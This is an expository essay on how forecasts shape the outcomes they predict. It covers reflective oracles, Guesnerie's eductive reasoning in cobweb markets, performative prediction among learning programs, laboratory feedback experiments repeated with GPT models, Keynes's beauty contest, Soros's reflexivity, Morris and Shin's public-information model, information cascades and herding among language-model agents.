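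Foster and Young's theorem relies on payoffs that vary by arbitrary amounts, so a player is almost never exactly indifferent between two moves. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can calculate, which rules out almost every number in a continuous range. Within that limit, the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two moves are worth exactly the same. This avoids the conditions of Foster and Young's theorem, which still holds for payoffs that vary at random.

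*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also presents a framework in which self-predicting agents predict one another consistently. Its main tool is the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the oracle that can make predictions in worlds containing other agents who predict in the same way. The paper proves that such an inductor exists. The agents initially give more probability to simpler worlds, and a world with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so they tend to treat their own behavior as evidence about what others will do.

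Real systems are a long way from this. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", although they prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that get closer and closer to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell when a guess is good enough. Their program fills in a table of answers to the first few questions, checks it for contradictions, and backtracks when it can't extend the table. At the precision they use, there are more than 10³⁰ possible tables for just ten questions.

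The theory also requires all the players to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify that. They speculate that it might be a reasonable assumption for people who share a culture. For example, one oracle could consistently have everyone keep left and another have everyone keep right, but two drivers who consulted different oracles would crash.

### Which forecast comes true, and when

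The 1954 argument shows that at least one forecast comes true, but there may be several. Suppose that no depositors leave a bank if they expect withdrawals of 20% or less, all of them leave if they expect 40% or more, and the share who leave rises steadily in between. This reaction has no jumps, and forecasts of 0%, 25% and 100% would all come true. A forecaster whom everyone believed could be right by announcing any of the three, and the choice would determine whether the bank survived. Repeated games can also have more than one correct forecast. In the prisoner's dilemma example, both players may cooperate forever or both may end up defecting forever, depending on what they believed at the start.

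Which mutual forecast turns out to be correct also depends on how players reason about their own choices. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once. If each treats the other's move as independent of its own, both defect. If they reason like the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and both cooperate. The copies predict each other correctly in both cases, but they do better when they cooperate.

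Two players can predict each other well and still both miss easy gains. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are playing. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each is almost certain that it would never win again if it left its routine, so neither tries. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the other player wins one third, although either could win every round by changing. Observing more rounds will not correct their beliefs, because neither player sees what happens when it leaves its routine.

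Leike and colleagues get around this with Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more likely ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Because this makes players try actions they would otherwise avoid, they approach an approximate equilibrium even in a game they had to learn by playing.

None of these results for players who reason about each other guarantees that they will learn quickly. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that play will eventually get close to equilibrium, but it doesn't specify when. The limit on Ann's mistakes can also be very high. If she gives each strategy a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program, a strategy whose shortest program is a million bits long starts at 2 to the power of −1,000,000. Before reaching the limit, she could then give even odds on a million moves that were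 in fact certain.

Even in a simple loop with one fixed point, people may never reach it, as with the forecasters who copied the last outcome when b was −1.5.

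## The case that the strength of the feedback decides

Forecasters may not find a correct forecast even when one exists, and whether they do may depend mostly on how strongly the outcome reacts to their forecasts. Economists developed this view for people who reason about one another, and machine learning researchers later reached similar conclusions about programs that learn from data.

Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, started from a model that John Muth used in 1961 to introduce rational expectations. This is the assumption that forecasts match, on average, what the true model of the situation implies. In Muth's model, farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price at which they will sell. Each farm is too small to affect the price, but the total harvest determines it. Each farmer therefore has to forecast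 how much the others will grow, which depends on the price they forecast. Muth argued that people forecast correctly because it is in their interest. Guesnerie thought this only half right, because a farmer's correct forecast has to allow for the other farmers' forecasts, which may be mistaken.

Suppose that buyers want A − Bp units at a price of p, and that farmers who all expect a price of p produce Cp units. A large B means that buyers react strongly to the price, and a large C means that farmers do. The price settles where buyers take the whole harvest:

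price = (A − C × expected price) / B

This is a linear loop with a strength of −C/B and a fixed point of A/(B + C).

Guesnerie asked how much the farmers could work out by reasoning alone, without past prices or any contact with one another. They all know A, B and C. They are all rational, they all know that they are all rational, they all know that they know it, and so on. Take A = 12, B = 2 and C = 1. Nobody buys anything at a price of 6, so the price can't be higher than that. No farmer will then grow more than a price of 6 would justify, so the harvest will be at most 6 units and the price at least (12 − 6)/2 = 3. Every farmer can work this out too, so the harvest will be at least 3 units and the price at most (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. The next two steps raise the minimum price to 3.75 and lower the maximum to 4.125, and if the farmers carry on, only the fixed point of 4 is left.

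Swapping the numbers, so that B = 1 and C = 2, leaves the fixed point at 4, but some buyers will now pay almost 12. If the farmers all expected a price of 12, they would grow 24 units, twice as much as buyers would take for free, and the price would fall to zero. The farmers already knew that the price couldn't be below zero, so they have learned nothing, and the range stays at 0–12 however long they think.

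A rational farmer can then expect any price in that range. A price of 12 is possible if the others grow nothing because they expect a price of zero. A price of zero is possible if they grow 12 units because they expect 6, and a price of 6 is possible if they expect 3. The chain of expectations can go on forever without reaching an impossible price. In the first market, it soon reaches one. A price of 6 would again require farmers to expect zero, but a price of zero would require them to grow 12 units because they expected a price of 12, and everyone knows that nobody will pay more than 6.

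Guesnerie proved that reasoning of this kind leads to a single price if B is greater than C, but leaves every price between zero and A/B possible if B is smaller. This condition makes sense because the harvest is easy to predict if farmers hardly respond to prices, and a small price cut is enough to sell a large surplus if buyers respond strongly.

Some changes to the market make the reasoning easier. If half the farmers plant in winter, and the other half plant in spring after seeing how much the first half planted, C only has to be less than 2B, provided everyone starts out knowing that the price will be fairly close to the fixed point. A government can provide that knowledge by promising to keep the price above a floor or below a ceiling. If the promise is credible and the market has no random shocks, the government may never have to spend anything. But a promise isn't enough if the feedback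 is too strong. When B = 1 and C = 2, farmers can work out from a floor of 3 that the price will be between 3 and 6, but they can't narrow the range any further.

### Learning over the seasons

Suppose the farmers stop reasoning about one another and expect last season's price. If that price was 6 in the first market, the following prices are 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, the same numbers as the limits the farmers found by reasoning. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern the prices trace between the supply and demand curves.

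The numbers match because both processes repeat the same calculation, finding the price that would result if everyone expected a given price. The market does this once a season, while a farmer can reason through it many times in an afternoon, each time using the highest possible price to find a new lowest one, or the lowest to find a new highest one. Guesnerie says this reasoning takes place in "notional time".

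However, farmers who learn from experience can also be cautious. In the second market, copying the last price doubles the distance from the fixed point each season, until the price hits zero. Suppose instead that farmers move their forecast only halfway from its old value to the latest price. If they first expect 5, the price is 2, so they next expect 3.5. The price is then 5, so they expect 4.25, and the next price is 3.5, so they expect 3.875. Their forecast's distance from the fixed point of 4 halves every season, even though reasoning alone would not lead them there.

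Guesnerie considered all the rules that mix the old forecast with the new price in this way. If reasoning leads to the fixed point, all of these rules do too, and some also reach it when reasoning does not. In a linear loop, reasoning narrows the range of forecasts toward a single one only if b is between −1 and 1. Learning can succeed for any b below 1, however negative, as long as people revise their forecasts slowly enough.

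Bao and Duffy (2016) used this difference in *Adaptive versus eductive learning* to test which account better describes people. Their participants' path to the fixed point looked like a mixture of the two. An earlier draft, *Adaptive vs. Eductive Learning* (Bao and Duffy, 2014), put more weight on experience, because learning over time better predicted whether a group would reach the fixed point at all.

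### Many programs learning at once

Machine learning programs have the same problem when developers retrain them on data that the programs' forecasts have affected. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. The feedback is negative when a program predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, because staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. It is positive when a program predicts that a patient will probably die, because doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient dies.

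Researchers call a model performatively stable if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining it on the data it brings about gives the same model back. Early proofs that retraining reaches such a point relied on weak feedback, as Guesnerie's did. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) summarizes them. For a single program, the strength of the feedback is how far the data move when the model changes, multiplied by how far retraining moves the model when the data change. The proofs require this strength to be below 1. In 2023, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues extended the result to several programs, requiring the square root of the sum of the squared individual strengths to be below 1. If each program has a strength of 0.3, eleven programs meet the condition and twelve do not.

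A system without the guarantee won't necessarily go wrong, but *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) showed that it can. In the paper's model, several programs forecast the same outcome from the same set of measurements. Each program's forecast is a weighted average of the measurements, with weights that add up to 1. When a program's forecast rises by one unit, the outcome falls by an amount called the program's influence. If all the programs raise their forecasts by one unit, the outcome falls by the sum of their influences, L, so b is −L.

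After each round, every program shifts some weight toward the measurements that would have made its last forecast more accurate. The learning rate determines how much it shifts. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under fairly mild conditions, low enough learning rates bring all the programs to the same stable set of weights, which also minimizes their total error. But they proved that for any fixed learning rate, however low, the weights can behave chaotically once L is large enough. That proof covers programs that use two measurements and share a learning rate.

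The danger comes from each program correcting its own error without allowing for the others, which are making the same correction. In the example that Piliouras and Yu simulated, the stable weight on the first measurement is 0.7. Their formula implies that each round multiplies a small distance from 0.7 by the following amounts, if all the programs start with the same weights:

| Total influence | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.01 |
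|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 8 | −0.89 | 0.62 |
| 9 | −1.10 | 0.58 |
| 14 | −2.15 | 0.37 |
| 47 | −9.08 | −1.02 |

The weight settles at 0.7 if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.05 and an influence of 1 for each program, eight programs settle, but adding a ninth makes all of them overshoot by more each time. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 46 programs. At any fixed rate, enough newcomers will push the programs over the limit. A single program with enough influence has the same effect.

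The weight has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without bound past the limit. It may at first alternate between two values. At a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, Piliouras and Yu found chaos. A weight that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and in their simulation it showed no sign of settling after 100 rounds.

Chaos here has the exact meaning that the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. A chaotic system has an infinite set of starting points, too many to list, from which any two paths repeatedly come as close together as you like but always separate again. The process isn't random, but someone who knows the rule exactly and the starting weight almost exactly may be unable to predict the weight much later. The theorem doesn't show that a typical starting point behaves this way, so the simulation is useful extra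 evidence. The erratic behavior also persisted when Piliouras and Yu made the programs learn from small, noisy samples.

In these swings, high forecasts lower the outcome, and everyone sees the error and corrects it too far. In a bubble, by contrast, high forecasts raise the price and so seem to be confirmed. Feedback in a market of competing hedge funds is usually positive in this way, so one of Piliouras and Yu's illustrations fits the swings poorly. They ask whether competition among too many hedge funds could make a market unpredictable, with each fund's influence representing its capital. Traffic, which they also mention, fits better. If several navigation apps predict a jam on the same road and send their users elsewhere, the road empties, and the next round of predictions may fill it again.

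### A stable average

Farina and Perdomo's conclusion seems to contradict all this. They proved that learning programs become stable in a certain sense, no matter how many there are or how strongly they affect the outcome. Their theorem is about regret, the difference between a program's total error and that of the best single model it could have used throughout. A program has low regret if this difference, averaged over all the rounds so far, shrinks toward zero, which many standard learning methods guarantee.

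Suppose that every program has low regret, and that all of them return to the models they used in a randomly chosen past round. On average over the choice of round, no program could do noticeably better by always using one fixed model instead. The mixture of past models is therefore stable, even if none of the models in it is stable by itself.

Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with a single program whose forecasts lie between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is one half or less, and 0 if it is higher. As in the jumping election, no forecast can come true. A program that retrains only on the latest outcome will forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and will be completely wrong every time. If the program instead forecasts the average of all the outcomes so far, its forecasts approach one half. For example, if the first outcome is 1, its next forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5.

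The outcome keeps alternating between 0 and 1 forever, and each forecast misses by about a half. But the average outcome settles at one half, which is also the single forecast that best fits the record, so the program stays near it. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of a similar jump in Wisconsin's public schools, which gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating jumped at that cutoff.

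The theorem is compatible with Piliouras and Yu's result. To achieve low regret, a program usually has to lower its learning rate over time, and Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for gradient descent, the most common learning method, assumes shrinking steps. Piliouras and Yu's programs never lower their learning rate. If those in the chaotic simulation divided it by the square root of the round number, by the third round it would be low enough for small distances from 0.7 to shrink. But a program whose steps keep shrinking also responds more and more slowly when the world changes, so its developers have a reason to keep the rate fixed.

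Farina and Perdomo say that their result helps explain why common learning methods "prevent runaway feedback loops". That is true of the average over a program's history, but it may not help anyone who has to plan for tomorrow's outcome. Regret also compares a program only with forecasters who never change their model. If many programs together made an outcome alternate between 0 and 1, a newcomer too small to affect it could notice the pattern and predict it perfectly. Stability also doesn't guarantee a small error, as Perdomo's example of useless forecasts showed. Farina and Perdomo's theorem removes the limit on loop strength, but the stability it gives is of a weaker kind.

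### Equal strength, opposite signs

If only the size of b mattered, a loop with a strength of 0.95 would behave much like one with a strength of −0.95. The two loops do behave nearly alike when forecasters copy the last price. In both, the forecasters take about 14 rounds to halve their distance from the fixed point, and 9% of the distance is left after 50 rounds. Heemeijer and colleagues tested whether the loops also behave alike when the forecasters are people, in the experiment with groups of six.

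*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), a working paper on the same experiment, describes the setup. In February 2003, 78 people, mostly students of economics and related subjects, forecast prices in a laboratory in Amsterdam. Six groups forecast prices in a cobweb market, with negative feedback, and seven in an asset market, with positive feedback. The participants knew in general terms how their market worked, but not the equations. In the asset market, b depends on the interest rate, and at a rate of 5% per period it is 1/1.05, or 20/21. The experimenters chose the supply and demand curves in the cobweb market to make b exactly −20/21, so that the two kinds of market differed only in the sign of the feedback.

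Under negative feedback, prices swung widely for a few periods, but in most groups they settled close to 60 well before period 10. Under positive feedback, members of a group agreed with one another almost at once, but usually on a price other than 60. At least four of the six were forecasting within 5% of the actual price by period 4, compared with period 8 under negative feedback. The price drifted slowly up and down around 60, and in two groups it stayed mostly above 60. An occasional wild forecast did little harm under negative feedback, but under positive feedback it sometimes set off new swings. Heemeijer and colleagues concluded that negative feedback supports the rational expectations hypothesis, whereas positive feedback makes large fluctuations and lasting deviations likely.

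Hommes describes one group in a market with positive feedback that settled on a price of around 30 within two or three periods. Like the mistake of the group that all forecast 70, this shared mistake is hard to notice under positive feedback. It would be obvious under negative feedback, so a group there can agree only on a price near 60.

Caution also has opposite effects in the two markets. Suppose that people again move their forecast halfway toward the last price. Under negative feedback, this reduces the forecast's distance from 60 by almost 98% in one round, because the last price is almost as far from 60 as the old forecast but on the other side. Under positive feedback, the distance shrinks by only 2.4% a round and takes 29 rounds to halve. The habit that helped the farmers in the second market slows the correction of a shared mistake when the feedback is positive.

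Many participants in the positive markets followed trends. On average, when the price had just risen by 3, they added about 2 to their next forecast, whereas participants in the negative markets ignored trends. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* explains the difference with a model in which people keep switching to whichever rule of thumb has recently worked best. Under negative feedback, a cautious rule works best and the price settles. Under positive feedback, trend-following works best because a price that everyone expects to rise does tend to rise, and the swings continue.

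The size of b still matters when the feedback is positive. In a common number-guessing game, players choose numbers between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. This is a positive loop with b = 2/3 and a fixed point of zero, and groups typically get close to zero within four or five rounds. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*, asked why this game settles so much faster than the asset market. The two differ in loop strength, in what players know and in how they are paid, so Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran new versions to separate these causes. They concluded that loop strength was essential. A group whose shared guess is 30 away from the fixed point misses the outcome by 10 in the guessing game and by only 1.4 in the asset market.

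Both games meet Guesnerie's condition, so unlimited reasoning would solve either of them. Narrowing a range of 0–100 to less than one unit takes 12 steps of reasoning when b is 2/3 and 95 when b is 20/21. Real players reason much less than that. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments with the guessing game, which Sonnemans and Tuinstra review, almost all first guesses were consistent with zero to three steps. The groups' guesses approached zero in later rounds without any deeper reasoning, so the players must have lowered them mainly by learning from the results.

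### The same experiment with language models

In March and April 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the Amsterdam experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in place of the six people. OpenAI has since replaced both models with far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The models received nearly the same instructions as the students and saw all past prices. They had to explain their reasoning before each forecast, and the researchers varied how many of these past explanations each model could see.

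When the models could see their last three explanations, the sign of the feedback mattered for them too. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 reached the fixed point in 10 to 15 rounds, not much slower than people, while GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, and GPT-3.5 went through long swings without settling. Both models followed trends only under positive feedback, where GPT-4 did so about as strongly as the students had. When GPT-4 could see only one explanation, it didn't reach the fixed point in either kind of market.

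The models also differed less from one another than people do, which may help explain why they were slower under negative feedback. Different errors mostly cancel out, but if six forecasters make the same error and respond to it in the same way, they will all be wrong again in the other direction. Hommes thinks disagreement helped the human groups, because their forecasts stayed far enough apart in the first ten periods to steady the price. The six copies of GPT-3.5, which mostly expected the price to stay near its last value, disagreed less.

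## The case that forecasters amplify one another's errors

Six copies of one language model may repeat a mistake because they reason alike. People who reason differently can also end up sharing a mistake if they try to match or learn from one another. A shared mistake doesn't always affect what is being predicted. If ten economists copy a bad estimate of last year's inflation, the actual rate stays the same, and better data will eventually expose the error. But when thousands of investors copy a bad estimate of a company's value, the share price moves, which may affect how well the company does.

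In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The winner was the reader whose picks came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. It doesn't help to pick the faces you find prettiest, or even the ones you think most people find prettiest, because the other competitors are guessing too. Keynes thought investors had reached "the third degree", where they try to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that some went further.

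Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth 30 but expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. Keynes pointed out that paying 25 for it today would not be sensible, even if the investor is right about its worth. This game of predicting the market's valuation doesn't need foolish players. Professionals can play it among themselves, as in musical chairs, where everyone knows that some players will end up without a seat.

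Keynes used "speculation" for forecasting the psychology of the market and "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life. Investors who practice enterprise could correct mistaken prices, but he doubted they would dominate the market. Their forecasts are harder to make, and they need more money to withstand short-term losses. Mistaken share prices also affect what companies build. It makes little sense to start a business if a similar one is cheaper to buy, but founders may fund even an extravagant project if they can immediately sell the shares at a profit.

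His evidence was mostly anecdotal. For instance, he repeated a story that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, even though investors should have expected ice to sell well then.

### Soros's reflexivity

George Soros puts more emphasis on how prices change what they are supposed to measure. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from two principles. Fallibility means that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly. Reflexivity means that these imperfect views influence the situation through people's actions. Thinking has a "cognitive function", understanding the world, and a "manipulative function", changing it to one's advantage. When people do both at once, the facts no longer provide an independent check on their beliefs. For example, saying "I love you" may change how the listener feels, and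 the listener's response may change how the speaker feels.

In financial markets, a wrong price can alter an asset's fundamental value, the price that its expected future payments justify. A company with overpriced shares can issue more of them and so raise its earnings per share, at least for a while. Easy credit raises property prices, which reduces defaults and makes lending look safer, so banks lend more. The lenders mistakenly think that the property's value doesn't depend on their lending. Soros argues that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it, and that the two strengthen each other until people can no longer ignore the gap between expectations and reality. The trend then reverses. Prices usually fall faster than they rose, because investors who borrowed have to sell.

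Soros reserves the term "positive feedback" for processes that drive views and reality further apart. A loop strength b above zero is not enough to cause this. In a linear loop where people predict that the last outcome will repeat, a mistaken rise dies away whenever b is between zero and 1. The kind of boom Soros describes needs a stronger loop or people who follow trends.

He says one can test whether reflexivity explains and predicts events better than the efficient market hypothesis, which he describes as the view that markets tend toward equilibrium and deviate from it only at random. Some of his narrower claims are easier to check. If he is right, investors' errors should be correlated, and overpricing should temporarily improve a company's earnings or a country's debt ratios. Booms that rely on borrowing should build slowly and end abruptly, while floating currencies should rise and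 fall in more symmetrical waves.

The boom–bust model as a whole is much harder to refute. Soros allows that negative feedback can end a boom at any stage, and the model doesn't predict when the boom will turn. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and Soros accepts that by Popper's standards both his own account and the orthodox one are pseudo-scientific. Soros also cites his trading record, but a good investor with a mistaken theory could have a similar record.

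The main criticism is that reflexivity is obvious. Soros partly agrees, but says the idea deserves attention because economists have "studiously ignored" something so commonsensical. That overstates the neglect, since in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani had already studied forecasts that change outcomes, and Guesnerie later worked out when people could reason their way to a correct forecast. Soros's objection to treating correct forecasts as the norm, rather than as an extreme case, is stronger. Responding to Soros's challenge in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2013) argue that economists can build fallibility into mathematical models and still test them against data.

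Soros also proposed that social science should have its own methods, because only social systems have thinking participants. He partly withdrew this proposal after reading Beinhocker (2013), who wanted researchers to study a spectrum from physical to social systems. He still thought the separation useful in the near term, but conceded that it could do more harm than good in the long run.

### The pull of a public source

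In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) derived a formula for how far an error spreads, which neither Keynes nor Soros had given. In their version of the beauty contest, many people each choose a number that they want to be close both to the truth, such as the real state of the economy, and to the numbers the others choose. They put weight r on matching the others and 1−r on matching the truth. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the truth, and each person also has a private one. The precision of an estimate, which is 1 divided by its average squared error, is α for the public estimate and β for each private one.

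The best number to choose is (1−r) times the truth you expect plus r times the average choice you expect. That is the same as forecasting the outcome of a linear loop whose fixed point is the truth and whose strength, b, is r. Morris and Shin showed that everyone will then give the public estimate this weight:

weight on the public estimate = α / (α + β(1−r))

If both estimates have a precision of 1, the weight is 0.5 when r is zero and 0.83 when r is 0.8.

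Higher-order expectations explain the increase. Suppose the public estimate is 80, Ann's private estimate is 60, and the two are equally precise. Her best guess at the truth is 70, so she expects the others' private estimates to average 70. But they have also seen the 80, so she expects their guesses to average 75. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect one another's guesses to average 77.5, and the next step gives 78.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 80, because the others have all seen the public estimate but not hers. The more Ann wants to match the others, the more the later steps count. When r is 0.8, she chooses 76.7, although she trusts the public estimate no more than before.

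In a large group the private errors cancel out, but the error in the public estimate remains. The table shows what happens if the truth is 60, the public estimate is 80 and the private estimates are equally precise and average 60.

| Loop strength | Weight on the public estimate | Average forecast | Outcome | Average forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
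| 0.5 | 0.67 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 3.3 |
| 20/21 | 0.95 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 0.9 |

When b is zero, the public error makes the forecasts less accurate but leaves the outcome at 60. As b rises, the forecasts move further from the truth and closer to the outcome. At 20/21, the feedback strength in the Amsterdam experiment's positive-feedback market, almost the whole error passes into the outcome, and the forecasters see their forecasts miss it by less than one. Under negative feedback, people rely more on their private estimates, because each does better by differing from the rest.

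Morris and Shin concluded that if r is above one half, making a public estimate from a central bank or government more precise can leave people's choices further from the truth on average, because people lean on it even more. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, showed that this happens only in a narrow range of cases. More precision does harm only if α/β is below (2r−1)(1−r), which is never more than one eighth. The average squared error of the public estimate must therefore be more than eight times that of a private one for the harm to occur.

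The worst case is r = 0.75. If β is 1 and there is no public estimate, the average squared distance between people's choices and the truth is 1. A public estimate with a precision of one eighth raises it to 1.33. With a precision of one half, the distance is back to 1, and with a precision of 1, it falls to 0.68. Central banks spend far more on data than any private forecaster, so Svensson thought the harmful case extremely unlikely. He did not dispute the formula for the weight, which implies that a mistake in a useful public source still has a large effect.

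In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. A mistaken conventional wisdom that has already taken hold may affect everyone's estimates, including the central bank's. In their example, the bank can sometimes do better by ignoring one of its two sources because that source shares an error with people's private estimates, even though ignoring it makes the bank's announcement less precise. They also worried that a bank that shapes market expectations and then looks to the market for guidance will "see merely its own reflection". In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) found that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on the economy directly.

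### Learning from earlier forecasts

Errors can spread even among people who gain nothing by matching one another. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. They all initially think A has a 51% chance of being better, and each then gets a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first.

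The second person sees the first go to A and infers that the first person's tip favored A. Her own tip for B cancels it, so she goes by the original 51% and chooses A as well. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

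Economists call this an information cascade, in which people do best to follow earlier choices whatever their private evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often cascades go wrong. The model could describe analysts who announce in turn whether they expect a company to meet its profit target. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and each analyst's private evidence is right 70% of the time. The analysts hear earlier announcements but don't see the evidence behind them, and they toss a coin if they can't decide.

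Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Suppose she announces yes. If Bob's evidence also favors yes, he agrees. If it favors no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. When Carol hears two yeses, she knows that Bob may have tossed a coin, but his announcement is still some evidence for yes. From the two announcements alone, she puts the probability of yes at 75%. If her own evidence favors no, that falls to 57%. Either way she announces yes, and so does everyone after her. If Bob had announced no, the two announcements would have canceled out and Carol would have followed her own evidence, as Ann did.

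If the true answer is yes, the first two analysts both say yes 59.5% of the time, both say no 19.5% of the time and disagree 21% of the time. A disagreement restarts the process with the next pair, so 19.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%, of cascades end up wrong. The chance that ten analysts finish without starting a cascade is about 1 in 2,450.

An analyst working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and listening to the others helps only a little. If 101 analysts revealed their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. They do much worse in a cascade because the evidence of everyone after Bob is lost.

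A cascade breaks easily because it rests on so little evidence. Each extra yes in a cascade adds none, so even after a thousand yeses, one new piece of public evidence for no, as reliable as a single analyst's, would be enough to make the next analyst follow her own evidence again. Conformity is harder to break when people gain by matching one another. For example, each extra driver who keeps left gives the others more reason to do so.

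The company's profit doesn't depend on what the analysts announce, so its accounts will eventually reveal a cascade of wrong forecasts. If the analysts were forecasting whether a bank would survive, depositors might react to the announcements and make an otherwise wrong forecast come true.

Cascades also depend on people being limited to coarse answers. If Bob could announce a probability, he would say 50% when his evidence conflicted with Ann's, and Carol would know what he had seen. Adding a few options may not be enough to prevent a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which people can answer only 0%, 50% or 100% and are penalized by the square of their error. If Ann's evidence is right 70% of the time, her expected penalty is 0.3 if she answers 0% or 100%, whichever her evidence favors, and 0.25 if she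 answers 50%. She therefore answers 50% whatever her evidence, and everyone after her does the same.

Prices provide another check on herding, because a share becomes more expensive as more people buy it, which makes following them less attractive. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that if investors choose when to act instead of taking turns in a fixed order, herds can survive both adjustable investments and visible prices, even though each seems to rule herds out. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, reports that flexible prices seem to discourage herding in experiments. But in a field experiment that the 2021 survey cites, professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade sometimes followed other people's mistakes instead of their own evidence.

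### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters who publish exact numbers can still go wrong if they average in one another's forecasts without considering what evidence those forecasts already reflect. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol have independent and equally good evidence. Ann's evidence alone points to a forecast of 40, while Bob's and Carol's each point to 70, so weighting the three equally would give 60. Ann publishes 40. Bob averages that with his own 70 and publishes 55. Carol averages her 70 with both published forecasts and also gets 55.

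A newspaper that averages the three published forecasts will then report 50. Ann's evidence reached Carol twice, once directly and once through Bob, and it makes up two thirds of the newspaper's figure instead of one third.

Adding more forecasters doesn't solve the problem. If everyone takes a simple average of their own evidence and all the earlier forecasts, Ann's evidence makes up half of every forecast after her own. Across the first n forecasts, the weights on her evidence add up to (n+1)/2. The next forecaster averages n+1 numbers, so dividing that total by n+1 gives one half again. Ann's evidence therefore makes up half of even the hundredth forecast, where equal weighting would give it 1%.

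Carol could avoid the mistake if she knew how Bob had made his forecast. His 55 already includes Ann's evidence, so Carol should ignore Ann's forecast and give Bob's twice the weight of her own evidence. That gives (2 × 55 + 70)/3, or 60. But forecasters often don't know what went into other people's numbers. Someone who heard ten analysts in a row say yes and treated their answers as independent would put the odds at almost 4,800 to 1. If the analysts were in a cascade, the true odds would be about 3 to 1.

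AI forecasters that can see a market price face a similar problem. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on one such system, compares it with the best language-model forecaster from an earlier study. On questions where the earlier forecaster could see the price, its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) was 0.109. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. The newer system scored 0.075 with the price, which shows that an AI can improve a market forecast. But a trader who averages that system's forecast with the price counts the price twice.

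*The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that research on language-model forecasting has focused on accuracy rather than on how strongly different models' errors are correlated. The correlation matters because ten accurate models that make the same errors are little more useful than one.

### Herding among language models

Language models can also follow one another's choices directly. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar music, using 168,480 agents built from 13 models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and for some the list also put the most popular songs first.

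The researchers ran each model once without counts, using a larger group of agents, and eight times in each version with counts. Random halves of the group without counts recommended much the same songs, but the eight runs with counts ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs were listed at the top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent agents did.

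On average, the counts pulled the models several times further from their independent choices than they pulled people in the original experiment. The comparison is rough because the people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list put popular songs first. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any in the study, so they may herd even less. There is no correct answer about which song is best, so the experiment shows influence more clearly than error.

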